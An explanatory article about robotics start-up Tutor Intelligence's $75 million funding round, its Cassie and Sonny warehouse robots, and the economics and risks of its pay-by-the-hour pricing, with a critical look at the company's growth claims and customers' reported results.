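# Tutor Intelligence's $75 million funding round and its robots paid by the hour

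## The company and what it announced

On 2 November 2026 Tutor Intelligence, a robotics company in Watertown, Massachusetts, announced that it had raised $75 million in venture funding. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture firm, led the round, and two earlier backers, Union Square Ventures and Neo, also invested. The company says it has now raised $117 million in total. Tutor calls the round its Series B. A SiliconANGLE news report included in *Tutor Intelligence*, the company's profile on the job board Simplify, calls it a Series A, but Tutor closed its Series A in December 2025.

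Tutor puts its robots in other companies' factories and warehouses and charges for their work by the hour or by the pick. Customers pay nothing upfront and sign no long-term contract, and Tutor installs the robots, maintains them and updates their software, as Dina (2026), in *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M from a16z for robots paid by the hour*, reported from the company's statement. Tutor's website also offers the robots for outright sale with an annual service plan, according to TrustList's *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M Series B for warehouse robot fleets*. The robots mostly handle supermarket goods such as breakfast cereal, snacks, sweets, cosmetics, toys and household items. Tutor makes two robots, Cassie, which has one large arm and moves boxes, and Sonny, which has two arms and handles single items. Both connect to the internet so that people elsewhere, whom the company calls tutors,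 can guide a robot when it gets stuck.

Tutor Intelligence's core business is palletizing, which means stacking boxes on a pallet for storage or shipping. Depalletizing means taking them off again. A pallet is a flat platform, usually wooden, that a forklift can lift with its load. Factories palletize finished goods at the end of a production line and depalletize supplies at the beginning. A case is a closed box of goods, and a pick is one completed movement of an item or case from one place to another. A SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is one distinct product in one size and packaging, so small and large boxes of the same cereal are two SKUs. Warehouses change their SKUs all the time, and engineers used to write code to adapt a robot arm to each new item. This is a large part of why so many firms still stack boxes by hand.

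Tutor wants to replace that coding with learning. A robot's policy is the trained program that turns what the robot senses, such as camera images, into what it does next, such as arm movements. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on data from many robots and tasks so that it can serve as a common starting point for all kinds of policies. Where a policy fails, Tutor can fall back on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements remotely. The person's commands also serve as training data, since they record a movement that worked in a situation the policy could not handle.

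### What the investors bought

In a venture round, a start-up creates new shares and sells them to investors. The company receives the cash, with no interest to pay and no repayment date. The investors profit only if somebody later buys their shares for more than they paid, usually in a takeover or on a stock exchange. Rounds are named in order, starting with seed, then Series A, Series B and so on. In each one, a lead investor normally sets the price and terms, which the others accept. Simplify describes the typical Series B company as one that has proved its business model and needs money to expand quickly, and it rates Tutor's $75 million as above average for the stage. These labels are conventions, and a company does not have to prove its business model to call a round Series B.

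The new investors' share of Tutor equals the money they put in divided by the company's value after the round, but Tutor did not disclose a valuation. For example, $75 million would buy a quarter of the company at a valuation of $300 million, but a tenth at $750 million. To give investors the same return, the company would eventually have to be worth two and a half times as much in the second case as in the first.

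Union Square Ventures and Neo invested again, which is mildly encouraging because, as existing shareholders, they presumably knew Tutor's revenue and the size of its fleet. But they also had earlier stakes to protect, so their investment is weaker evidence than that of Andreessen Horowitz, the new investor.

### From an MIT laboratory to a Series B

Josh Gruenstein, now chief executive, and Alon Kosowsky-Sachs, now chief technology officer, both built robots as a hobby before they met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2020 they were working on deep learning for robots in the same laboratory there. Gruenstein recalled in *Tutor $34M Series A*, an open letter of December 2025, that they thought the field needed more data, while their colleagues thought it needed better algorithms. Image recognition and language processing had advanced by using enormous datasets, but nobody had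 collected anything comparable for robots because it would cost millions of dollars, perhaps billions.

To cover the cost, they decided to have the robots do useful work for paying customers, which also produces data. The data improves the models, and better models can do more jobs, which puts more robots in the field to produce more data. Gruenstein calls this a flywheel. It required hardware, manufacturing, sales and maintenance as well as research, far more than a university project could handle, so the two founded a company out of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They incorporated it in February 2021, according to TrustList.

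Robots that learn from production data are hard to place with customers at first, because without that data they work badly. Tutor got around this by having a person drive its first pilot robot remotely the whole time. The robot went to a perfume company in New Jersey and "was 0% autonomous", Gruenstein said in Automated Warehouse's *Tutor Intelligence gets Series A to scale warehouse robot fleet*. In December 2025 he placed the pilot "two or three years back", which means 2022 or 2023. *Rapidly deployed robots at industrial scale*, Union Square Ventures' note explaining its investment, says the robot was running autonomously after a few months of production data. Tutor still had remote tutors on call in December 2025 for robots that met something new, so "autonomously" probably means most of the time, with human help available.

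Neo led the seed round. Union Square Ventures led the $34 million Series A, and Fundomo co-led it, according to Gruenstein. The Series A brought the total raised to $42 million, up from $8 million.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and anything else before the Series A | Before December 2025 | About $8 million | Neo (seed) | About $8 million |
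| Series A | December 2025 | $34 million | Union Square Ventures | $42 million |
| Series B | November 2026 | $75 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $117 million |

Tutor raised about 93 percent of its total funding within eleven months. Before that, it operated on roughly $8 million from investors plus payments from customers. By December 2025 it had a team of more than 60 and robots at work "from coast to coast", as Gruenstein put it. Tutor also said in its Series A release that its customers included a Fortune 50 supply chain network and several Fortune 500 food companies, but did not name them. This is a frugal record for a company that builds its own hardware, and it counts in Tutor's favour, but it also means the company has little experience of spending as much money as it now has.

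In the spring of 2026, between the two rounds, Tutor opened Data Factory 1, a hall of 100 Sonny robots in Watertown built to produce training data. *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI* (Demaitre, 2026) named two customers for Cassie, the food company BetterBody Foods and the packing firm Productiv, and gave a price of $14 to $18 an hour. In September, seven weeks before the funding announcement, Tutor launched second-generation versions of both robots. *Tutor Intelligence launches second-generation intelligent warehouse robotics with a classroom* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Cassie, which had worked from a fixed position, could now drive across a warehouse floor, and that Sonny had gone from a research platform to a product.

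Tutor plans to spend the new money on training its robot foundation model and on manufacturing and deploying Sonny and Cassie. It needs cash for manufacturing and deployment because, when it charges by the hour, it pays for each robot up front and recovers the cost gradually, whereas a company that sells robots recovers its costs on delivery. "We can hardly build robots fast enough," Gruenstein said in the announcement. If so, production limits Tutor's growth, and more money should help directly. The remark is hard to check, since it could reflect either high demand or slow production.

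Andreessen Horowitz gave a more ambitious reason for investing. Raghu Raghuram, a general partner at the firm and former chief executive of the software company VMware, argued in the announcement that robotics research overcomes its limits through deployment. He said Tutor starts with what a working site needs and works backward to the distribution, hardware and research required. He expects robots that keep learning across a widening range of sites to progress from specialized skills to general ones. This argument extends the founders' flywheel to a larger goal, and it depends on the empirical claim that data from paid work improves the models fast enough to matter.

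Gruenstein's post on the round, as summarized by TrustList, says the number of remote tutors has to grow more slowly than the number of robots, a condition that affects profit. He also points to the size of the market. By his figures, US businesses installed 38,000 robots in 2025, and roughly nine in ten American factories and warehouses have none. That could mean a large opportunity, or that robots have not been worth their price in most buildings. Gruenstein argues that cheaper and more adaptable robots change whether they are worth buying.

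### The growth claims and the missing numbers

Tutor says its robots work in almost four times as many facilities as a year earlier. It also says that nearly a third of the organizations that received its robots in the past twelve months were existing customers adding more. The company forecasts that its fleet under contract will exceed 1,000 robots before 2028, and it plans to build all of them in the United States.

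Tutor did not disclose its revenue or how many robots it has at work today. The release also left out customers' names, the number of tasks completed and total operating hours, according to a trade report in Simplify's collection. Private companies seldom publish such details, and Tutor had no duty to, but without them outsiders can hardly assess the claims it did make.

The fourfold growth in facilities could mean going from 5 sites to 20 or from 50 to 200. A company with 20 sites may have won them through its founders' personal contacts, with engineers on hand whenever something broke. To run 200, it would need a sales force, a repair network and a product that works without its inventors present. Fast growth is also much easier from a small base, since a company with 5 sites needs only 15 more to quadruple.

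The number of facilities is also a loose measure, because a warehouse with one robot counts as much as a warehouse with twenty. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote in its account of the announcement, which Simplify reprints, that the company had twice as many robots as a year before, in almost four times as many facilities. Dina mentions only the facilities, as does Bipsiq's *Tutor Intelligence Raises $75 Million in Series B Led by Andreessen Horowitz* (2026). If the doubling is right, the average site has about half as many robots as it did. For example, a fleet of 100 robots in 25 buildings, four to a building, would have become 200 robots in 100 buildings, two to a building. One innocent explanation is that new customers start with one or two machines and add more once they trust them. Still, the robots earn the money, and by this figure their number doubled rather than almost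 quadrupled.

In its earlier Series A release, Tutor Intelligence said its robots had "tens of thousands of hours" of production experience. A robot working one eight-hour shift, five days a week, runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so 10 to 45 robots would take a year to accumulate 20,000 to 90,000 hours. Tutor had been operating robots for two or three years by then. This rough estimate suggests that the fleet numbered in the dozens rather than the hundreds at the end of 2025, though the company may have counted only the hours it could use for training.

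Nearly a third of the organizations that received Tutor's robots in the past year were already customers, which shows that some buyers wanted more robots after using them and that more than two thirds of the recipients were new. The figure does not measure loyalty, because Tutor calculated the share from the organizations that received robots and not from its existing customers. Suppose 30 organizations received robots and 10 of them were already customers. If Tutor had 12 customers at the start of the year, most of them took more robots, which would be excellent. If it had 60, five in six did not. The figure also leaves out customers who returned their robots, as those without a long-term contract are free to do.

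The 1,000 robots are a forecast, and accounts differ on how firm it is. Dina writes that Tutor "expects" to reach the number, The Robot Report says it is "on track" to, and Bipsiq calls it a target. On Gruenstein's figures, 1,000 is under 3 percent of the robots that US businesses installed in 2025, though it could be a very large increase over Tutor's present fleet. A robot "under contract" may not be at work yet, or even built. TrustList also found that the usage plans on Tutor's website run from month to month, so a contract that counts toward the 1,000 in December 2027 could end by the following February.

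## The two robots and the work they do

Cassie has the easier job of Tutor's two robots because it handles closed cases, which are much simpler for a machine than the single items Sonny handles. Cassie has worked for paying customers since at least July 2025. Sonny became a product only in September 2026, and no named customer is known to pay for its work yet.

### Cassie

Cassie is one large industrial arm on top of a wheeled cabinet. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, reported that it weighs 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms). A vacuum gripper at the end of the arm holds each case by suction, which works on any surface flat and airtight enough to seal against. The arm lifts up to 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms).

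Demaitre gave Cassie's top speed in May 2026 as 14 cases a minute. A SiliconANGLE report from November, which Simplify reprints, gave it as up to 18 items a minute, depending on the package. The newer robot may be faster, but both figures are maximums, and Tutor may have measured them on different boxes. Either speed would be quick for this kind of machine. Some ready-made palletizing cells with arms of about the same strength are advertised at no more than 7 picks a minute, although one pick can lift several small cases.

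In December 2025 Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that Tutor had designed the first-generation Cassie for "stationary case-handling tasks". The mobile second generation can also tow thousands of pounds, according to Dotson. A fixed robot stands idle whenever its line stops, and somebody with a forklift has to bring it empty pallets and take away full ones. A mobile robot could serve several lines and fetch some of the pallets itself. Tutor launched the mobile version in September 2026, although Demaitre had already described, after a trade show in April, a Cassie that moved from station to station. The customer results Tutor cites predate the launch, so they probably come from fixed robots.

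### Why boxes are hard for robots

In a conventional robot cell, an engineer programs the arm point by point. To move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, for example, the engineer steers the arm above the end of the conveyor and saves that position, called a waypoint. The engineer then lowers the gripper onto the box, saves another waypoint, and continues through the lift, swing and release. To fill the rest of the pallet, the program adds an offset for each box, moving right by one box-width at a time and then up by one box-height. The arm repeats the sequence quickly and precisely, even if a box is out of place.

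Pallets and boxes are often out of position or damaged. If a forklift driver sets down a standard 48-inch pallet five degrees askew, its far end is about four inches out of place, and an arm that follows fixed waypoints will stack boxes over the edge. A crushed box is lower than its programmed height, so the gripper may close on nothing, and if the box is in the bottom layer, everything above it tilts. Boxes also come open because they were poorly sealed, or shift in transit and end up on the floor, as Plastics Technology noted in an article on warehouse robots. Depalletizing adds another problem because somebody else built the pallet. In a camera image, the gap between two tightly packed boxes can look much like the taped seam down the middle of one.

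A robot that follows fixed waypoints needs an engineer to return for each new SKU, which brings new dimensions, a new stacking pattern and sometimes a new gripper. Cassie instead uses cameras to find each box, and its policy determines where to grip it. Jeff Pulley, a facility manager at BetterBody Foods, told Demaitre that the robot can build on a skewed pallet and straighten boxes. Both problems cause robots with fixed waypoints to fail, and a customer's account of Cassie handling them is better evidence than a supplier's list of features.

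Gruenstein compares Cassie with automation projects that cost a million dollars and take many months to program, which are at the expensive end of the market. Cheaper, ready-made palletizing cells can run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet, and many let a worker type in the size of a new box. Cassie handles mixed, damaged or badly placed boxes better than these machines do. A plant that ships one product in one sturdy case has little use for Cassie, and a conventional high-speed palletizer would be faster.

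### Installing a robot

Tutor delivers a robot within 30 days of signing, and the robot typically starts work a day after it arrives, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tutor Intelligence raises $34M to scale fleet of AI-powered warehouse robots* (2025). The customer does its part of the installation beforehand. Pulley said the hardest part at BetterBody was setting up the electrical supply and the air drop, a pipe that carries compressed air down from an overhead main. Cassie presumably needs the air for its gripper, because forcing compressed air through a narrow nozzle is a common way to produce suction.

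The crew then places the robot where the arm can reach both the conveyor and the pallet. Integrators, the firms that design and build conventional cells, usually bolt the arm to the floor. ProSource's *Tutor Intelligence, Inc*, a trade directory entry on Tutor's palletizer, describes a machine with a small footprint that needs no permanent installation, so a plant could move it when the layout changes. Next, the crew sets up the safety zones and connects the robot to the line. Cassie's input-output module takes signals from outside sensors, such as one that detects a box at the end of the conveyor.

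A worker sets up the job on a tablet in one of several languages, and Tutor says this requires no coding or setting of waypoints. The robot still has to learn how the plant wants its pallets built, which Gruenstein acknowledges varies by customer. While it handles its first cases, remote tutors can help when it gets stuck. At BetterBody, Tutor's team was also on site, and Pulley said they had the robot plugged in and running in a few hours. Deployment takes minutes according to Simplify's profile of Tutor, and a day or two according to Gruenstein. These times probably count from different starting points, and none seems to include the electrician's work.

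Tutor says Cassie can take a continuous flow of SKUs with very little changeover time. But Paul Baker, chief financial officer of the packing firm Productiv, told Demaitre that programming a new SKU still takes a day, down from five. That is a large improvement, but it suggests Cassie can't handle every new box unaided. Perhaps most of the day goes on stacking patterns and test runs. The delay would matter much more to a contract packer that gets new products every morning than to a plant that adds one a month. Tutor also updates the software on all its robots every two weeks, so a box that caused trouble at one site may cause less at the next.

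### Working near people

A conventional robot cell usually has a fence around it, because a fast arm with a heavy load can kill someone. Cassie uses lidar, a sensor that sweeps a laser beam around and measures how long the light takes to return. Software divides the floor into zones and slows or stops the robot when somebody enters one. In *Sensor-Based Virtual Fences for Industrial Robot Safety*, Abo Saleh, Grahn and colleagues replaced an industrial robot's fence with three lidar zones at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They wanted a layout that a factory could change without moving barriers.

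Demaitre reported that Cassie's safety features include lidar zones and compliance with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share space with people. One of its methods, power and force limiting, allows a robot to touch a person if it moves gently enough to keep the contact below limits based on pain thresholds for each part of the body. An arm that swings a 50-pound case every four seconds could hardly meet those limits, so at full speed Cassie presumably relies on another method, speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it.

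The necessary distance is the sum of how far the person can walk while the robot detects them and stops, how far the arm travels before it starts to brake, and how far it travels while braking, plus an allowance for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches in ahead of the body. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the specification's usual assumption, and the arm moves toward them at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a halt in 0.5, the person covers 0.96 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 during it, for a total of 1.31 metres before the allowance. If the arm moves twice as fast and takes twice as long to brake, the total grows to almost 3 metres. A faster robot therefore needs more empty floor around it, or it will keep stopping for people who walk past.

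Safety scanners are also rated for reliability, on a scale from level a to level e. Robot safety standards have generally required level d where a person's safety depends on the function. DigiKey's *How to Select and Integrate Multi-Dimensional Safety Systems* describes small lidar units that meet level b, which makes them better suited to an outer warning layer than to triggering the final stop. Demaitre does not give the level of Cassie's scanner.

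In 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its general standard for industrial robots, and folded the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the part that covers complete installations, so ISO/TS 15066 is no longer the main document to ask about. The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A Cassie that drives across a warehouse also falls under R15.08, a separate American standard for industrial mobile robots. These standards are voluntary in the United States, which has no federal workplace regulation specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect their workers.

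The older label doesn't mean Cassie is unsafe, since the new edition kept the same basic approach. But compliance also depends on the gripper, the load, the speed and the floor plan, so every site needs its own risk assessment. A buyer should ask to see that assessment, made against the 2025 standards, and ask for a new one if the robot moves to a different part of the building.

### What Productiv and BetterBody Foods report

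Only two customers have put their names to results, and their own managers supplied all the figures.

| Customer | Reported result | Who supplied it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productiv | 99.9% quality | Paul Baker, chief financial officer | Not given |
| Productiv | Helped to ship 350,000 kits | Paul Baker | Not given |
| Productiv | Programming time for a new SKU cut from five days to one | Paul Baker | Not given |
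| BetterBody Foods | 36% saving against the cost of a worker | Jeff Pulley, facility manager | Apparently July 2025 to April 2026 |

Productiv, based in Richmond, Virginia, packs kits for online retailers and for makers of medical devices and cosmetics. A kit is a set of different items in one package, and Productiv assembles 30 million a year, with 10 to 15 items in each. It considered other force-limited robots and humanoids before it started using Cassie for palletizing. Baker judged the robot on four measures: how many SKUs it could handle, how accurately it placed them, how long packing took, and how long a new SKU took to program. He told Demaitre that Tutor had met all four and that the robot kept up with the line and was profitable from the first day.

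The 350,000 kits are a serious trial, but they make up just over 1 percent of Productiv's annual output, or about four days' work for the whole company. The 99.9 percent is harder to interpret because Baker did not define a failure. If it means one misplaced case in a thousand, a robot at full speed would make a mistake about every 71 minutes, which might be fine for a crooked box but much less so for a collapsed pallet. The figure could also count cases that a remote tutor rescued as successes. That would be reasonable from Productiv's point of view, since the pallet came out right, but the figure would then measure Tutor's service rather than the robot's autonomy.

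Baker told Manufacturing Dive that Tutor's robot works at least as well as a person at Productiv's Dallas warehouse. Productiv is also testing about 15 other robots on varied jobs that need more dexterity, and those robots perform below human level. This comparison is useful because Productiv uses robots from several suppliers. It suggests that Cassie succeeds partly because Tutor chose a job that robots can now do.

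BetterBody Foods makes products such as peanut butter powder, avocado oil and chia seeds. It installed two palletizing robots in Lindon, Utah, and one in Greenfield, Massachusetts, in July, which must mean July 2025 because Pulley was speaking in April 2026. He said the robots cost 36 percent less than the worker who would normally load and unload the pallets. He did not break the figure down, so it may leave out the electrical work or the time employees spend looking after the robots. BetterBody hopes to add three more Cassies within a year and a half. Its plan to double the fleet after nine months of use is more persuasive than the percentage, though it may not follow through.

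Both men attended Tutor's open house in Watertown in April 2026, and Manufacturing Dive described the customers there as running pilots. Customers who attend a supplier's event are a selected sample, since a company that had returned its robots would have little reason to come. Their accounts show that Cassie can do useful paid work at a few sites, but not how well it does at a typical one. The two accounts cover only four robots for certain.

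### Sonny

Sonny has two arms and a roughly human upper body. Each arm has six joints, which Gruenstein told Koetsier is the fewest that allow a hand to reach any point at any angle, in the spring 2026 video interview *Want to see 100 humanoid robots learning how to work?* Specifying the hand's position takes three numbers, and specifying its orientation takes three more. The robots in Data Factory 1 had one camera on the head, one on the chest and one on each hand, so they could see into a bin where their own arms blocked the view. Kosowsky-Sachs told Manufacturing Dive that Tutor relies on cameras because the smartphone industry has made them cheap, while motors and other sensors remain expensive.

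People pack most goods into boxes by hand because items such as bags of crisps are hard for robots to handle. A bag has no fixed shape, its crinkled film lets air leak under a suction cup, and its shine can cause errors in a depth camera's readings. A gripper has to hold the bag firmly enough not to drop it, but without crushing the contents. Bags in a bin also lie on top of one another, so lifting one moves the rest. Sonny's simple grippers have flexible fingers that bend around what they press against, which solves part of the problem mechanically. Gruenstein expects to need more complex hands later, but said the robots had not yet reached the limits of the simple ones.

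A second arm makes some jobs possible, such as holding a bag open while filling it, and helps the robot keep pace with a line built for two-handed people. In the spring, most of the robots still switched between their left and right hands instead of using both at once. Sonny has the same industrial arms that Tutor already uses at customers' sites with Cassie, so the mechanical risk is fairly low, and the open question is how well the policy works.

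Tutor first presented Sonny by video at a packaging trade show in February 2026, as a robot for packing cases. In its notice for the show, the company called the presentation a research preview and said it was not selling a system. When journalists toured Data Factory 1 on 22 April, the robots stood on fixed boxes and most of their attempts failed. Many had been running for only a few days. TechFirst's *Watch 100 humanoid robots learn in public*, Koetsier's newsletter on his visit, describes grippers closing on air and arms reaching for things that were not quite there. Gruenstein said the robots needed several more months of research before industrial use, and in May he was optimistic about starting pilots by the end of the year.

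On 16 September, less than five months after the tour, Tutor launched a second-generation Sonny on wheels. Dotson described it as fully deployable, able to move around a warehouse and handle objects by itself. It works among shelves, picking up small items and moving them between bins. According to the SiliconANGLE report that Simplify reprints, it finds items with two kinds of depth camera. A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to bounce back, and a stereo camera compares two views. Tutor also hopes to use Sonny to assemble products and maintain equipment.

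The timing fits Gruenstein's forecast, and months of training on 100 robots could plausibly have produced a large improvement. But Tutor has not published a success rate for Sonny, or a speed comparable to Cassie's 14 cases a minute. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of robot capabilities, found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and warned against assuming that a skill shown in one setting will transfer to another. Epoch AI points out that long hours can make up for slowness. In a 20-hour day, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of a person's work, and one at a tenth does two. Long hours help with a backlog of orders that a robot can pick overnight, but not on a packing line, where the next item arrives in a few seconds whether or not the robot has finished the last one.

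In November Dina wrote that Sonny and Cassie both work in American factories and warehouses. If that is literally true of Sonny, some company has one on site, perhaps as a pilot, but neither Tutor nor any customer has named the company or said whether it pays for the robot. The two named customers were still waiting for Sonny in the spring. Pulley wanted it for multiple shifts once it was ready, and Baker called better dexterity the "next frontier". Productiv packs up to 15 different items into each of its 30 million kits. If Sonny could do that job at a competitive cost, it would have far more work there than Cassie does.

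## What it means to pay by the hour or by the pick

Under Tutor's usage-based pricing, customers pay for the hours a robot works or the picks it makes, not for the machine, so a robot that sits idle for a week should cost nothing that week. Robotics as a service (RaaS) is a broader term for any arrangement in which the customer pays over time for a robot that the supplier owns and maintains, including arrangements with a flat monthly fee that doesn't depend on use.

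A minimum monthly charge can make an hourly contract work like a subscription. Suppose a supplier charges $14 an hour but bills every customer for at least 160 hours a month, roughly one shift. The customer owes $2,240 even if the robot never moves, and owes more only if the robot works more than 160 hours. Tutor's advertised terms mention no minimum. Without one, a customer could keep an idle robot as a free spare, and Tutor would have to take it back or lose money on it, so the actual contracts may well include a minimum.

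### Tutor's prices and terms

In May 2026 Tutor told Demaitre that it charged $14 to $18 an hour for Cassie. By 3 November, according to TrustList, Tutor's website offered both Cassie and Sonny starting at $14 an hour, with support and model updates included. Tutor has not explained what determines whether a customer pays $14 or $18. When Manufacturing Dive asked in the spring what Cassie cost, Gruenstein declined to give specifics.

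The hourly price has risen slowly while the robots have improved. In October 2022, Tutor was leasing robots that load conveyors for $12 an hour, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence-Driven, Conveyor-Loading Cobots*. By 2025, it was charging $14 to $18 an hour for a palletizer that handled cases of up to about 30 pounds at no more than 10 cycles a minute, Pulpapernews' *Flexible cobot offers automation without upfront investment* reported. A year later, Cassie cost the same but lifted 50 pounds and moved up to 14 cases a minute. At $14 an hour, the price of moving one case at full speed fell from 2.3 cents to 1.7, though customers get the full reduction only if their lines can supply 14 cases a minute.

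Much less is known about paying by the pick. According to YesPress, a website that profiles companies, Tutor offers this pricing for fulfilment (putting together customers' orders) and claims to cut fulfilment costs by at least 20 percent. Tutor has not advertised a price per pick.

Customers can also buy the robots. The day after the announcement, Tutor's website offered them for outright sale with an annual service plan, but Tutor does not advertise a purchase price. Around the start of 2026, its home page promoted only the hourly service, so the company probably added the sale option later. Dina wrote in November that customers do not buy the robots, which probably describes the usual deal.

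Productiv's finance chief, Paul Baker, told Demaitre that "we didn't want to spend $150,000, but $14 per hour was competitive". He did not say which machine the $150,000 would have bought, but it is a plausible price for a conventional one. OEM Magazine's *Manufacturers Pay for Productivity Using Robotics-as-a-Service* estimates that a $40,000 robot can cost more than $200,000 in total once a plant has connected it to its other machinery.

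At $14 an hour, $150,000 pays for about 10,700 hours. A plant that runs one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, would take more than five years to spend that much, while one that runs three shifts would take less than two. An owner also pays for repairs and software, so the break-even point comes later, but hourly pricing still suits light users best. The heaviest users, who bring in the most revenue per robot, have the most to gain from buying one, from Tutor or another company.

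Paying by the hour is also attractive because the money comes out of the operating budget. A plant manager can often approve a running cost alone, while a $150,000 machine has to compete with other projects for capital and may wait until next year.

### Who bears which risk

A plant could buy a robot, lease one, subscribe to one or hire temporary staff. Under a lease, the customer makes fixed payments over a set period, often several years, and usually maintains the machine. A robotics-as-a-service (RaaS) subscription also has a fixed fee, but the supplier does the maintenance. Sacra's *Per-Robot Subscription Drives ARR* puts a subscription from Locus Robotics, which makes mobile warehouse robots, at about $2,000 per robot per month. In Built In's *What Is Robotics as a Service (RaaS)?*, the investor Seth Winterroth said that most of the robot companies he works with charge by the month under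 a term contract. A staffing agency charges for the hours its people work and tries to replace anyone who does not turn up.

The table shows who normally bears the cost when something goes wrong. The two rows for Tutor follow its advertised terms and assume no minimum bill.

| Arrangement | Idle time | Breakdown | Slow work | Obsolescence | Falling demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Customer | Customer, after any warranty | Customer | Customer | Customer |
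| Lease | Customer | Usually customer | Customer | Customer until the lease ends | Customer until the lease ends |
| Fixed monthly subscription | Customer | Supplier | Customer | Mostly supplier | Customer until the term ends |
| Temporary staff | Customer during a shift | Agency finds a replacement | Customer | Does not apply | Agency and worker |
| Tutor, by the hour | Tutor, except perhaps for short waits | Tutor | Customer | Tutor | Tutor |
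| Tutor, by the pick | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |

"Breakdown" in the table means the cost of the repair and of the robot's lost hours. The customer also loses production while the line is stopped, and suppliers rarely pay for that. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024), which cover the cloud version of its robot management software, give customers a 10 percent credit if the service runs for less than 99 percent of a quarter, and 20 percent if it runs for less than 95 percent. So a customer that loses a full week gets back a fifth of a software fee. Under hourly pricing, a customer whose robot is down for an eight-hour shift saves $112, which covers little of the loss if a truck leaves half empty.

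Obsolescence is a serious risk for this product. Anyone who bought a fixed Cassie in August 2026 owned the old model by mid-September, when Tutor launched the mobile one. Tutor has not publicly promised free exchanges, but an hourly customer could ask for the new model and leave if Tutor refused. Tutor would then need to find another customer for the older robot.

Tutor's pricing moves most of the risk from the customer to Tutor, rather than "eliminating risk", as its home page puts it. This makes economic sense because a plant with an idle palletizer can do little except sell it second-hand, whereas Tutor can send it to a busier plant and spread the loss over its whole fleet. But this works only if customers' bad months come at different times. In a recession, or in January after the holiday rush, customers would return many robots at once.

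### How the billing unit changes incentives

When a customer pays by the hour, the cost of moving one case is the hourly price divided by the number of cases moved in an hour. A robot that costs $14 an hour and moves 10 cases a minute costs the customer 2.3 cents a case. If it slows to 5 cases a minute, each case costs the customer 4.7 cents. If the contract instead sets a price of 2.3 cents a pick and the robot slows by the same amount, the customer's cost per case stays the same and Tutor's income drops from $14 an hour to $7.

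The customer's own line may be causing the slowness, though. If it delivers only 5 cases a minute, Tutor's income under pick pricing halves. A careful supplier would therefore want a minimum volume, or a higher price for slow lines, before agreeing to charge by the pick.

Each unit also encourages some bad behaviour. A supplier that charges by the hour gains nothing immediately from a faster robot, and its customer has a reason to save up boxes and run the robot in short, full bursts. A supplier that charges by the pick gains whenever its robots get faster, but it may rush or prefer jobs with light, regular boxes. If every pick costs the same, the customer may give the robot the heavy and awkward boxes and leave the easy ones to its staff.

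Gruenstein told Demaitre that Tutor's "no commitment" model aligns its incentives with its customers', whereas integrators make money from complexity. He is right about installation, because an integrator that bills for engineering time earns more from a difficult project, while Tutor earns nothing until the robot works. He is less obviously right about speed. Under hourly pricing, Tutor's only incentive to make a robot faster is the risk of losing the customer, and that risk falls once the plant has moved its palletizing staff to other jobs.

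### What counts as an hour or a pick

Sources describe Tutor's billable hour in at least two ways. A Design News supplier directory entry, from when the price was $12, says Tutor bills for each hour of "uptime", which normally means time when the robot is able to work. Union Square Ventures says Tutor prices its robots "by the hour of runtime", which could mean only the time when the robot is working.

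In an eight-hour shift, a robot might be broken for half an hour, wait an hour and a half for boxes and move cases for the other six hours. At $14 an hour, the customer would pay $112 if billed for the whole shift, $105 if billed for uptime or $84 if billed for working time. Over 250 such shifts a year, billing for uptime would cost the customer $5,250 more per robot than billing for working time.

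Whether idle time is billed matters most when the robot has to wait for an upstream machine. If a carton sealer jams, the palletizer after it still works but has nothing to do. The savings calculator on Tutor's home page asks for "hours of palletizing" per week, which suggests that customers don't pay for long waits, but no advertised term confirms it. Nobody would want to stop and restart billing for every ten-second gap, so a contract could, for example, pause billing once the robot has waited for five minutes.

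A **stuck robot** is different because it has stopped through its own failure. Tutor's price includes support, so the customer should not get a separate bill when a remote tutor frees the robot. It is unclear whether the customer pays for the time the robot is stuck, but a minute costs only 23 cents. How long the line has to wait matters far more, so the contract should state a maximum response time and what happens if Tutor misses it.

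A remote tutor may sometimes do most of an hour's work. On the advertised terms, the customer still pays the same price, and Tutor pays the tutor. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that customers care whether the robot keeps running, not whether it is autonomous, which is mostly true as far as the bill is concerned. But if the robot moves more slowly under remote control, an hourly customer gets fewer cases for its $14. A guaranteed minimum number of cases per hour would solve this and make hourly pricing more like pick pricing.

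If a pick means a completed movement, a customer who pays by the pick owes nothing for a case the robot drops, while an hourly customer has still paid for the time. Neither payment method settles who pays for the broken goods, which can cost far more than the robot's work. The price of a $50 case of food would buy more than 2,000 picks at 2.3 cents each. If the robot ruined one such case in a thousand, the average loss would be 5 cents a case, over twice the price of moving it. Most errors probably do no such damage, but a contract needs rules for who pays when they do, and for whether a crooked case that a worker has to straighten counts as a pick.

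The pricing looks most attractive when demand doubles for six weeks. A robot that normally works one shift can work two, and the bill doubles only for those weeks. If the robot already runs around the clock, the plant needs a second one. Delivery and installation can take up to 31 days, so the second robot might work for only 11 days of the six weeks. A staffing agency could probably send people sooner.

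Customers also tend to need extra robots at the same time. One robotics executive told Built In that a warehouse can need three or four times its average capacity in peak season. Tutor advertises a service that scales with demand, yet Gruenstein says the company can hardly build robots fast enough. A customer who depends on extra capacity in November should reserve it in writing, which would probably mean paying a fee on top of the charge for use.

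### What became of Formic

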